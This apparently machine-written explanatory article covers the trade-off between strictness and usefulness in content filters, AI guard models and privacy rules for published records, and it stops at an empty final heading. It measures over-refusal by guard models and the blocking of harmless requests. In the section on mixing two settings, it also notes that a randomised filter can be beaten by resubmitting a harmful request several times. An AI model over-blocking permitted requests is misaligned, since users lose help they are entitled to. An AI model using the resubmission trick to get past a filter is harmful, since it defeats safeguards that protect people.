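# Sudden loss of usefulness when safety and privacy filters are tightened

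## What tightening a filter does, and what counts as a sudden loss

A filter removes information or refuses requests to prevent harm. Examples include spam blockers, the rules a statistical office applies before it publishes personal records, and programs that screen questions sent to an AI model. Most filters have a setting, such as a cut-off score, a group size or an amount of random noise, that an operator can change to make the filter stricter or looser. Tightening a filter stops more harm but also takes more away from people who wanted nothing harmful. This loss often grows slowly, but sometimes one further step removes most of what was usable. Even without a sudden loss, the trade-off can become a bad one at strict settings. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) found that school and library internet filters at higher settings blocked much more health information but hardly any more pornography.

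A company that makes the filter on its AI system slightly too strict can lose a whole group of legitimate users while its safety figures look excellent. People who publish data also have to decide how strict to be each time they release a table. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards institute, says there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

### One filter at three cut-offs

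In all these cases, a rule with an adjustable setting removes some of the incoming items, and users receive the rest.

An imaginary AI service receives 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones in a day. A classifier, a program trained to sort text, gives each request a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious requests. The filter blocks every request that scores above a chosen cut-off, so lowering the cut-off makes the filter stricter. The scores are imperfect, so some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones.

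| Cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | False positive rate | Detection rate | Utility (share of harmless requests answered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 1% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 9 | 6% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 700 | 10 | 70% | 100% | 30% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items that it blocks. Utility is the value of what legitimate users still receive, measured here as the share of harmless requests that get an answer.

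Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 50 more harmless requests and three more harmful ones, or about 17 harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks another 640 harmless requests and one more harmful one. When harm is rare, a filter with a low false positive rate can still affect many people. At a cut-off of 0.5, the false positive rate is only 6%, yet 60 of the 69 blocked requests are harmless.

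The trade-off curve plots the utility that remains against the harm that still gets through, over all filter settings. The table gives three points on it: 99% utility with 40% of the harmful requests getting through, 94% with 10%, and 30% with none. The operating point is the point on the curve for the setting the operator uses. Statisticians usually draw the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate.

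In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, in front of a small language model and blocked every prompt that scored 0.50 or more. The share of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, and the share of harmless prompts that got none rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The blocked harmless prompts included "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59, and a question about choking an opponent in judo, which scored 0.88. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, so 10.8% is probably well above the rate for everyday traffic.

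The study counted 27 harmless prompts as unanswered. Jev had blocked 24 of them, and the study recorded the other three as refusals by the language model, although the model had answered one. Over-refusal means a model's refusal of harmless requests. Many papers also use the term for blocks by an outside filter, but the remedies differ, because an operator can move a filter's cut-off in a minute but usually has to retrain a model to change what it refuses.

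A filter's trade-off curve depends on the set of requests it is tested on. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used two sets of harmful prompts. On AdvBench, where the average score was 0.98, changing the cut-off over a wide range made little difference. On the unsafe half of XSTest, where the average was 0.87, looser cut-offs let many more prompts through. Guards also differ a good deal in how they balance missing unsafe prompts against blocking safe ones. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, reports that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones, while LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than miss rates.

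Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which concerns a model that the company deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked, uses two more terms. A safety margin is content that is probably harmless but that an operator deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful requests slip through. In the toy example, an operator who knowingly chooses 0.3 over 0.5 puts 640 harmless requests into the margin to catch the tenth harmful one. A fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. If a fallback answer is worth half a full one, utility at a cut-off of 0.3 is 65%, compared with 30% under plain refusal.

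### Jumps, steep stretches and drops made by the measure

People call a loss sudden in three different situations. Write U(s) for the utility at setting s.

A jump is a true discontinuity, where utility falls by a finite amount at a single setting. Its size is the difference between the two limits of U on either side of s:

J(s) = | lim U(t) as t approaches s from below − lim U(t) as t approaches s from above |

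J(s) uses an absolute value because a larger number means a stricter filter on some dials and a looser one on others. It is zero wherever U is continuous. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 harmless requests are copies of one automated message, each scoring exactly 0.40, while 100 others score higher and 300 score below 0.3. The filter answers 90% of harmless requests with the cut-off just above 0.40, but only 30% with it just below. The jump is 0.60, and no cut-off gives a utility in between.

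Any curve drawn from a finite list of requests has steps, because utility drops by 1/1,000 each time the cut-off passes a single harmless request. More data makes it possible to tell these small steps from a real jump. With ten times as many requests, the ordinary steps shrink to 1/10,000, while the drop at a cut-off of 0.40 stays at 0.60 as long as the automated message keeps its share of the traffic. Some filter settings, such as a minimum group size, take only whole numbers. The limits do not exist for these settings, so the difference in utility between neighbouring settings has to be used instead.

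A steep stretch is a narrow range of settings over which utility falls continuously but loses most of its value. The usual way to measure it is by its width:

W = | s₉₀ − s₁₀ |

Here s₉₀ is the setting at which utility has fallen to 90% of its value at the loosest setting, and s₁₀ is the setting at which it has fallen to 10%. Suppose now that the 600 requests have different scores, spread between 0.30 and 0.48, and that utility falls to 90% at a cut-off of 0.48 and to 10% at 0.24. The width is 0.24, so 80% of the utility is lost over about a quarter of the dial.

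Probability theory uses a closely related measure. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) defines the width of a transition as how much a parameter must increase for the probability of some property to rise from ε to 1 − ε, where ε is any small number. One of its examples is the probability that at least a third of N coins land heads, as the coins' bias towards heads increases. The curve is continuous for any finite N, but its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% takes an increase in bias of about 0.12 with 100 coins and about 0.012 with 10,000. A "sharp threshold" in this literature is therefore a steep stretch that narrows as the system grows, and in a large enough system it looks like a jump on a graph.

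A coarse dial has much the same effect. If the toy service's control panel offers only "low", "medium" and "high", standing for 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, utility falls from 94% to 30% in one click. When the underlying curve is steep but has no jump, a finer dial solves the problem, since 0.45 or 0.42 may be a good setting. A finer dial doesn't help when the curve jumps, so the operator would have to change the scores themselves, for instance by training the classifier to recognise the automated message.

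A measure of usefulness can make a small loss look sudden or hide a large one. Suppose the toy service reports only whether it answered at least 95% of harmless requests that day. It passes at a cut-off of 0.8 and fails at 0.5, which looks like a collapse, although only 50 more people went without an answer. It fails again at 0.3, so the report shows no change between 0.5 and 0.3, even though another 640 people lost service.

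The best-known dispute about such effects is over sudden gains, in which abilities seem to appear all at once as language models get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the evidence. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored arithmetic tasks by how many pieces of the answer needed correcting, performance rose smoothly.

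Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that this settles the question. The correct sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that outputs 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so a measure that scores this answer as nearly right is also flawed. They also cite work in which sharp transitions remain under continuous measures. Du and colleagues still found jumps when they scored models by the probability assigned to the correct choice, and Gu and colleagues found them in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly holds that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

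Scoring with partial credit is a good check when a graph shows a sudden loss of usefulness from tightening a filter, but it isn't always the right measure. Someone who needs a working program may get no use from nine-tenths of one, so an all-or-nothing score describes that person's loss correctly.

### Relabelling the dial

A weakness of the width W is that it depends on the scale used for the cut-off, which is often arbitrary. Suppose an engineer squares every score in the toy example and squares the cut-off to match. The requests stay in the same order and the filter blocks exactly the same ones, so users see no change. But the 90% and 10% points move from 0.48 and 0.24 to about 0.23 and 0.06, and the width shrinks from 0.24 to 0.17, which makes the loss look steeper.

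Rescaling the dial can also remove the steep part. This happens when the operator chooses what share of all requests to block instead of choosing a score threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) describes this as ignoring the scores and using only their order, as if they were evenly spaced. Nearly all requests in the toy example are harmless, so utility now falls in almost a straight line, and the width is about 0.79.

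Using a ratio instead of a difference helps only a little. Biochemists use both to measure how sharply a cell responds to a stimulus. *An Algebraic Approach to Signaling Cascades with n Layers* (2010) describes the difference as the stimulus needed for 90% of the full response minus the stimulus needed for 10%, and the ratio as the first divided by the second. In the toy example, the ratio is 2. Rescaling the scores from 0–1 to 0–100 leaves the ratio at 2 but multiplies the difference by 100. Squaring the scores, however, changes the ratio to 4.

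Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published results. Its setting is epsilon, the privacy-loss parameter, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection and more noise. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), curves of utility against epsilon often drop steeply at low values, yet under the Laplace mechanism, a standard way of generating the noise, utility falls linearly with 1/epsilon. Halving epsilon from 10 to 5 raises 1/epsilon by 0.1, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by 5, so the second halving reduces utility by fifty times as much. The same loss therefore looks like a cliff when plotted against epsilon and a straight line when plotted against 1/epsilon.

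The trade-off curve does not have this problem, because the setting is on neither axis. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a short proof of this for ROC curves. Let h be any relabelling that keeps the scores in order. A relabelled score h(S) is above a relabelled cut-off h(t) exactly when S is above t. Each cut-off therefore blocks the same harmful and harmless items as before, so both rates stay the same and only the number attached to each point changes.

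The slope of this curve is therefore the utility lost for each unit of harm stopped. Between cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.5, the toy service loses 5 percentage points of utility to stop 30 points of harm, a slope of about 0.17. Between 0.5 and 0.3, it loses 64 points to stop 10, a slope of 6.4. The slope at any cut-off depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful requests at that score. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists the property that the curve is a straight line where this ratio is constant. The curve becomes steep where the cut-off reaches scores with many harmless requests and few harmful ones. The area under the ROC curve, a popular one-number summary, can fail to show this at all. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that two classifiers can have the same area and still perform differently at the threshold that matters.

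People choose the units on the two axes. The curve changes shape if some harmful requests count as worse than others, or if some users' lost answers count as more serious than others'. Data publishers face the same issue with the risk-utility map, their version of the trade-off curve. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) uses such a map and reduces the choice between privacy and utility to a single weight, λ, on the privacy penalty. The meaning of λ depends on the scales the publisher uses to measure the two losses, and the trade-off is distorted if those scales are not comparable.

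## Content filters that score each item and block above a cut-off

To catch the tenth harmful request, the imaginary AI service had to block another 640 harmless ones. Any filter whose scores for harmful and harmless items overlap has to block many harmless items to catch the last few harmful ones, and a simple model shows how large that number can get.

### Why the last few percent cost so much

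Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of harmful items follow the same curve moved up by 3, written N(3,1). Most harmful items then score well above most harmless ones, but the tails overlap. Write Φ(x) for the share of N(0,1) that lies below x. With a cut-off at t:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − 3)

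An operator who wants a certain detection rate can solve the second equation for t and substitute the result into the first to find the share of harmless items blocked. Detecting 90% of harmful items requires a cut-off of 1.72, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the harmful average, and blocks 4.3% of harmless items. Detecting 99% requires a cut-off of 0.67, which is 2.33 standard deviations below that average, and blocks 25% of harmless items. Detecting 99.9% requires a cut-off of −0.09, which is 3.09 standard deviations below. This is slightly under the average harmless score, so the filter blocks more than half of harmless items.

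| Detection rate | Cut-off | False positive rate | Utility (share of harmless items let through) | Price of the next point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.5 points of utility |
| 99% | 0.67 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 12 points |
| 99.9% | −0.09 | 53.6% | 46.4% | 118 points |

The last column is the slope of the trade-off curve, which equals the height of the harmless bell curve at the cut-off t divided by the height of the harmful one. Here the ratio is e^(4.5 − 3t), so lowering the cut-off by 1 multiplies the slope by e³, or about 20. (The slope at 99.9% detection is 118, but only a tenth of a percentage point of detection is left to gain, so no operator ever blocks another 118 points of harmless items to gain one full point.) If there are 100 harmless items for every harmful one, as in the toy service, an operator at 99% detection blocks about 1,200 more harmless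 items to catch one more harmful item.

In this model, utility falls smoothly from 90% to 10% as the cut-off moves from 1.28 to −1.28. But an operator who sets the cut-off by detection target will see a sudden loss, because going from 99% to 99.9% sounds like a small improvement but removes 29 points of utility. A target of 100% removes all utility, since a bell curve has no lowest value. On a real test set, the lowest-scoring harmful item sets the cut-off for 100% detection, so one mislabelled example can put it almost anywhere.

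With a better classifier, the steep rise in blocked harmless items still happens, but it starts at a higher detection rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that in this kind of model the ROC curve depends only on the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. With a distance of 4 instead of 3, detecting 90%, 99% and 99.9% of harmful items blocks 0.3%, 5% and 18% of harmless ones. Even with a distance of 3, the area under the ROC curve looks excellent, at 0.98 out of a possible 1.

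Tightening a filter brings similarly diminishing returns with real scores, though they do not follow neat bell curves. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write out its reasoning and then label text as safe or unsafe. Averaged over nine test sets, it detected 13.8% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 1%, 32.2% at 3% and 46.0% at 5%. At its default cut-off, it detected 76.9% with a false positive rate of 15.3%. Between false positive rates of 1% and 3%, each extra percentage point of false positives added about 9 points of detection, compared with about 3 between 5% and 15.3%.

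### Jumps from tied and coarse scores

The bell-curve model has no jumps because no two items share a score, but many real filters produce only a few distinct scores. Suppose the same classifier outputs a rating from 1 to 5 instead of its exact score, with 1 for scores below 0, 2 for 0 to 1, 3 for 1 to 2, 4 for 2 to 3 and 5 for scores above 3.

| Ratings blocked | False positive rate | Detection rate |
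|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| 2 to 5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |

With rounded scores, an operator who needs 99% detection has to block everything rated 2 or higher, including half of the harmless items, rather than the quarter that the exact scores would have required. Utility drops from 84% to 50% in one step. Adjusting the cut-off more finely cannot make the drop more gradual, because rounding has removed the order of the items within each rating.

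Operators can get such ratings by asking a language model to grade each item, but models use rating scales unevenly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that grades for answer quality crowd near the top of the scale and often tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that using 99 levels instead of 9 drastically reduced ties for most methods of extracting a grade, though not for the simplest, which takes the most likely grade. A model gives a probability to every possible grade, and averaging the grades, weighted by those probabilities, could often separate two answers with the same most likely grade. Both studies graded quality rather than harm, but ties work the same way in either case.

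A scale of 0 to 100 may also be too coarse. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a verdict on each text and for its confidence in that verdict as a number up to 100. They compared this stated number with the probability that the model gave to the verdict word. With reasoning switched off and at most 1% false positives, the word probabilities detected 30.6% of harmful items on average and the stated numbers 10.0%. On the XSTest benchmark, the figures were 94.9% and zero. Yet the two scores ranked items in a similar order overall. The researchers suspect that the stated numbers are too coarse, and ties at the top would produce this result. If more than 1% of harmless items share the highest score, an operator with a 1% limit cannot block anything, because blocking even the top-scoring items would exceed the limit.

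Ties also cause mistakes in measurement. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that a program that adds tied items to an ROC curve one at a time can make the filter look better or worse than it is, depending on their order. Their procedure counts the whole tied group before it draws the next point, which leaves a straight line across the gap. No cut-off produces the results between the ends of that line. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a published evaluation that ignored this. Its software had no data point at the cut-off of 0.5, so it interpolated between neighbouring ones. For a filter based on a single yes-or-no question about each text, the evaluation reported a false positive rate of 50%. Direct counting gave 23 blocked items out of 1,500, or 1.5%, so the collapse implied by the published figure had not happened.

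### Guard models that are nearly always certain

A guard model is a language model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Its score is usually the probability it gives to the word "unsafe", rescaled so that the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1. Most scores are close to 0 or 1, which gives operators less fine control than a continuous score should allow.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. For several of them, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. A guard is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and so on for every level. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, with n items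 in a bin, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

Liu and colleagues regard an error above 10% as poor, and no guard averaged less than that. WildGuard did best on requests, with 14.4%, and a guard called MD-Judge did best on answers, with 11.4%. Good classification did not guarantee good calibration. On requests disguised to get past safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of blocked items that really are harmful.)

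Later work has found the same weakness and some improvement. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on the same items. All six general models were overconfident. On benchmarks that did not overlap with the guards' training data, the guards had an average calibration error of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents a guard with an average error of 8.75% and also counts the mistakes that guards make with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in that comparison, made substantially more of these confident mistakes than the new guard. Such mistakes matter a great deal when choosing a setting, because a harmless request that scores 0.99 stays blocked at almost any cut-off an operator would try.

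Guards that reason before they answer give even more extreme scores. Chegini and colleagues stopped a model after each word of its reasoning and recorded its current verdict. In one case, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% it lowered the detection rate of their trained safety model from 40.0% to 13.8%. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons about text and images were at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Na tested only one such guard, in a paper presenting a competing guard that does not reason.

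If scores close to 0 or 1 still differ in later decimal places and are in the right order, rescaling the cut-off setting would spread them out. But both studies found low detection at a fixed false positive rate, which suggests that scores are tied or in the wrong order, and rescaling cannot fix either problem.

Chegini and colleagues tested two partial remedies. First, they told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, and its detection rate on one test set rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at 1% false positives. Second, in tests of whether an answer was supported by its source documents, they averaged the scores from runs with and without reasoning. On questions about Covid-19, where reasoning happened to help, the detection rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the averaged scores.

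### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The most common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a fixed number T and converts the result back. Hu found that the best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 for the six general models, and that the correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.009 to 0.06, which gives an operator more room to place a cut-off between them.

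But temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it also just relabels the cut-offs and leaves the trade-off curve unchanged. One of Hu's models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged the same 85% of harmless content before and after the correction. Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which measures how a guard scores an empty input and corrects its other scores for that bias. With only two labels, this method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the same number for every item, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off. It reduced most guards' error on requests but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

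Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, see a deeper problem in using a yes-or-no guard's score to adjust strictness. The score estimates how likely an item is to break one particular policy. An operator who wants a looser filter usually wants to permit milder violations, but even a mild violation can receive the highest score. They had annotators sort 4,000 requests and answers into five levels of severity. A strict policy allowed only the benign level, a moderate policy also allowed the second, and a loose policy allowed the third as well. They then chose a new cut-off for each guard under each policy.

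Choosing new cut-offs did not solve the guards' problems. On requests, Qwen3Guard's F1 score was 83.0% under the strict policy and 67.1% under the loose one. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67% under the strict policy. Half of the items were harmful under that policy, so a filter that blocked everything would score exactly two thirds. The best cut-off for Llama Guard 3 therefore probably blocked everything.

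Ding and colleagues instead trained a model to rate severity from 0 to 100, which scored 84.0% and 78.3%. Part of the fall under the loose policy comes from the F1 measure and affects every guard. Only a quarter of the items count as harmful under that policy, and F1 goes down when harmful items are rarer, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. Severity is also hard to grade. The language model that first labelled the benchmark agreed with the human annotators on only 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of answers.

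### The Kaiser study of school and library filters

In 2002, Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues at the University of Michigan took up the same question about strictness in the study behind *See No Evil*, from KFF (then the Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation). The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the study that December. A 2000 federal law required schools and libraries to filter out pornography or risk losing federal funds. By the time of the study, 73% of public schools and 43% of libraries used some kind of filter, according to KFF Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*.

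The researchers searched six search engines for 24 health topics and for pornographic terms, which gave them 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. They ran these sites through six filtering products, each at three levels of strictness. InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content* lists the products as N2H2, Websense, SurfControl, SmartFilter, 8e6 and Symantec.

On average, the products blocked 1.4% of health sites at the least restrictive level, 5% at the intermediate level and 24% at the most restrictive. They blocked 87% of pornographic sites at the least restrictive level and only 91% at the most restrictive. Going from the least to the most restrictive level therefore blocked about 690 more health sites and about 20 more pornographic ones. The level mattered more than the choice of product, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information,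 Study Says* (2002).

Sexual health suffered far more than the average suggests. The filters blocked 9% of sexual-health sites at the least restrictive level and 50% at the most restrictive. Searches for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay" lost about a tenth of their harmless results at the loosest level and between 20% and 27% at the intermediate one. CBS News' *Internet Filters Can Work* gives figures by topic for the strictest level:

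| Topic | Health sites blocked at the most restrictive level |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 6.9% |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 23% |
| Pregnancy | 32% |
| Birth control | 35% |
| Safe sex | 50% |
| Condoms | 55% |

The products also differed in which sites they blocked. At the strictest level, 91% of the safe-sex sites were blocked by at least one of the six products.

The study included a poll of 20 school districts and library systems that used filters, and only one had chosen the least restrictive level. A spokesman for N2H2 said the study's results "laid to rest" the argument that filters against pornography also block health information, but that was roughly true only of the least restrictive level.

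The three levels behind these numbers were not three cut-offs on one score, although the large loss of utility for very little extra detection looks like the steep end of an overlap curve. The Communication Initiative's *Digital Pulse* described what each level covered. The least restrictive level blocked only pornography. The intermediate level, modelled on one state's school network, added subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material. The most restrictive level added every category that a school or library might plausibly want to block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating.

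Most of the loss between levels therefore probably came from the added categories. That would also explain why the detection of pornography barely improved, since a rule against tobacco sites finds little pornography. Overlap between useful pages and the pages being targeted still played a part within each category. Even with only pornography blocked, the filters removed about 10% of safe-sex results but 1.4% of health sites overall, presumably because pages about condoms share words with pornographic ones. KFF's vice president, Vicky Rideout, similarly said that a filter aimed at sites that encourage the use of drugs, alcohol or tobacco can also block sites that help people avoid them.

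To undo a loss caused by a cut-off, the operator has to accept more harm or find a better classifier, but if a bundle of categories is responsible, the operator can switch off the few that cause the loss and keep the rest. Schools have done little of this. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025) reports that an investigation the year before had found districts blocking far more than federal law requires, including sex education, suicide-prevention resources for LGBTQ+ students and ordinary research sites.

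### Mixing two settings

Suppose a library sets half of its computers to the least restrictive level in the Kaiser study and half to the most restrictive. A visitor who sits down at random will find 12.7% of health sites blocked and 89% of pornography, which is halfway between the two levels on both counts. Other proportions give other points on the line between them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states the general rule. If a filter uses setting 1 with probability p and setting 2 otherwise, then

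false positive rate = p × FPR₁ + (1 − p) × FPR₂

and the detection rate follows the same formula. *FROC* (2024) extends this to three classifiers, where a random choice among them can reach any point in the triangle between them.

Choosing at random between two cut-offs removes the jump in utility from the five-level rating. Blocking ratings of 3 and above detected 97.7% of harmful items and blocked 16% of harmless ones, while blocking 2 and above detected 99.9% and blocked 50%. An operator who applies the stricter rule at random 60% of the time detects 99% of harmful items and blocks 36% of harmless ones. As the probability of using the stricter rule rises from 0 to 1, average utility falls smoothly from 84% to 50%. The jump came from the filter's design, which treated all items with the same rating alike, and was not inherent in the problem. Mixing the two rules is still worse than using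 the exact scores, which would have detected 99% of harmful items while blocking 25% of harmless ones.

Mixing helps only where the trade-off curve has a gap or a dent. On the smooth curve from the bell-curve model, an operator could reach 99% detection by mixing the 90% and 99.9% settings, but this would block 49% of harmless items, while a single cut-off with the same detection rate blocks 25%. Provost and Fawcett therefore draw the convex hull, a line around the outside of all the available points. A setting inside the hull is never the best choice, however the operator weighs missed harmful items against blocked harmless ones, because some setting or mixture on the hull does better. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) shows that isotonic regression, a form of recalibration, produces the same hull by merging neighbouring scores whose order contradicts the data. Merged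 scores are tied, so an operator who wants a point between the remaining cut-offs must again choose at random.

Few operators would want to run a filter this way, because a random rule is easy to beat by trying again. Under the 60% mixture, a harmful request rated 2 has a 40% chance of getting through, and someone who sends it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) gives the example of a bank that flips a coin for applicants with borderline credit scores. If applicants can keep reapplying until they are approved, the rule becomes in effect a single cut-off at the lower score. In a content filter, persistent attackers would in effect face the looser setting, while harmless users who ask once and give up would be blocked whenever the stricter one applied.

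Random blocking is also hard to defend to the people it affects. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) raises the objections that the operator ignores information it already has about each case, and that people lose out because of bad luck rather than because their cases are more doubtful. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to replace a random rule with a fixed one that has similar average results. A fixed rule gives the same item the same answer every time, so an attacker can't get a blocked item through by resubmitting it unchanged. But the paper notes that an earlier construction of this kind typically gave similar individuals very different answers, and in a content filter an attacker could exploit that by changing a few words.

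When many items share the same score, an operator usually does better to recheck them with a second classifier or a human reviewer. The gain depends on whether the filter is less confident about the items it gets wrong. When Hu assumed that reviewers would take the half of the items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful content, it was still 24.7%.

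## Publishing personal records only in groups of look-alikes

Tied scores make a content filter harder to adjust, but publishers of personal records create ties on purpose, because a record that looks the same as several others is hard to trace to one person. They adjust the level of protection by setting a minimum size for the groups of look-alikes they publish. A larger minimum protects people better, but it makes the records vaguer and removes some of them.

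### Quasi-identifiers and three rules for groups

Deleting names does not make records anonymous. In 1997 a Massachusetts health insurer compiled a database of state employees' hospital visits. It removed names and addresses but left in postcode, date of birth and gender, then shared the database widely with researchers. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, recounts how Latanya Sweeney, then a student, bought the public voter records for $20 and found that only one hospital record matched the state governor's details.

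Postcode, date of birth and gender are quasi-identifiers, attributes that name nobody but that an attacker can look up elsewhere and match. What the attacker wants to learn, such as a disease, is the sensitive attribute. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least k records. Clifton and Tassa, in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, give an example with six patients, whose diseases the publisher leaves unchanged:

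| Original age and postcode | Disease | 3-anonymous version | Version that is also 3-diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 10145 | measles | 21–28, 1xxxx | 21–53, 1xxxx |
| 21, 10141 | hepatitis | 21–28, 1xxxx | 21–53, 1xxxx |
| 21, 12238 | hepatitis | 21–28, 1xxxx | 21–55, 122xx |
| 55, 12256 | flu | 48–55, 12xxx | 21–55, 122xx |
| 53, 12142 | angina | 48–55, 12xxx | 21–53, 1xxxx |
| 48, 12204 | angina | 48–55, 12xxx | 21–55, 122xx |

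The publisher has generalised the quasi-identifiers here by replacing exact ages with ranges and shortening postcodes. Another method is suppression, which means deleting a value or a whole record, and it is useful for outliers. Adding a 13-year-old from postcode 97550 to the younger group would widen its age range to 13–28 and force the publisher to remove its postcodes entirely, so deleting that record may do less damage.

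In the 3-anonymous version, an attacker who knows a 21-year-old in postcode 12238 can still infer hepatitis with a probability of two thirds. In its usual form, l-diversity limits this by requiring that no sensitive value makes up more than 1/l of any group. In the last column, each group contains three different diseases, so the probability falls to one third. But the age ranges are now so wide that they give almost no information about age.

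t-closeness requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. If a disease has share p in the group and q in the table, one common measure of the distance is

D = ½ × Σ | p − q |

and D may not exceed t in any group. Both groups in the 3-anonymous version have a distance of 0.5, while both groups in the last column have a distance of 0.17. Clifton and Tassa stress that publishers need these rules in addition to k-anonymity, not instead of it.

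### How three yes/no attributes can empty a table

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 records, and the quasi-identifiers divide them into 1,000 cells, one for each combination of values. With k = 5, a record survives only if at least four others share its cell, and the publisher suppresses the rest. If records fall into the cells at random, each cell being equally likely, then the number of others in a record's cell follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ records per cell,

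share of records that survive = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

Each new yes/no attribute that splits people evenly doubles the number of cells and halves λ.

| Yes/no attributes added | Cells | Average records per cell | Records that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 73% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 24% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 4% |

A publisher gets little warning of this. Going from 20 records per cell to 10 lowers utility, measured as the share of records that survive, by only one percentage point, but the next three halvings lower it by 95 points. Raising k has a similar effect. With an average of 10 records per cell, 99% of records survive at k = 5, 67% at k = 10, 14% at k = 15 and under 1% at k = 20. The publisher can save the records by dropping the three new attributes, but then nobody can study those attributes.

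Real records are not spread evenly, which reduces the loss. An attribute that closely follows another creates few new occupied cells. Lopsided attributes also remove fewer records. If each of the three new attributes applies to only 10% of people, independently of the others, 68% of records survive instead of 4%. But nearly all the surviving records belong to people with none of the three traits. Among people with at least one, fewer than 1 in 100 records survive. A researcher studying a rare condition could therefore lose almost all the relevant records from a table that looks mostly intact.

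### Aggarwal's argument about many attributes

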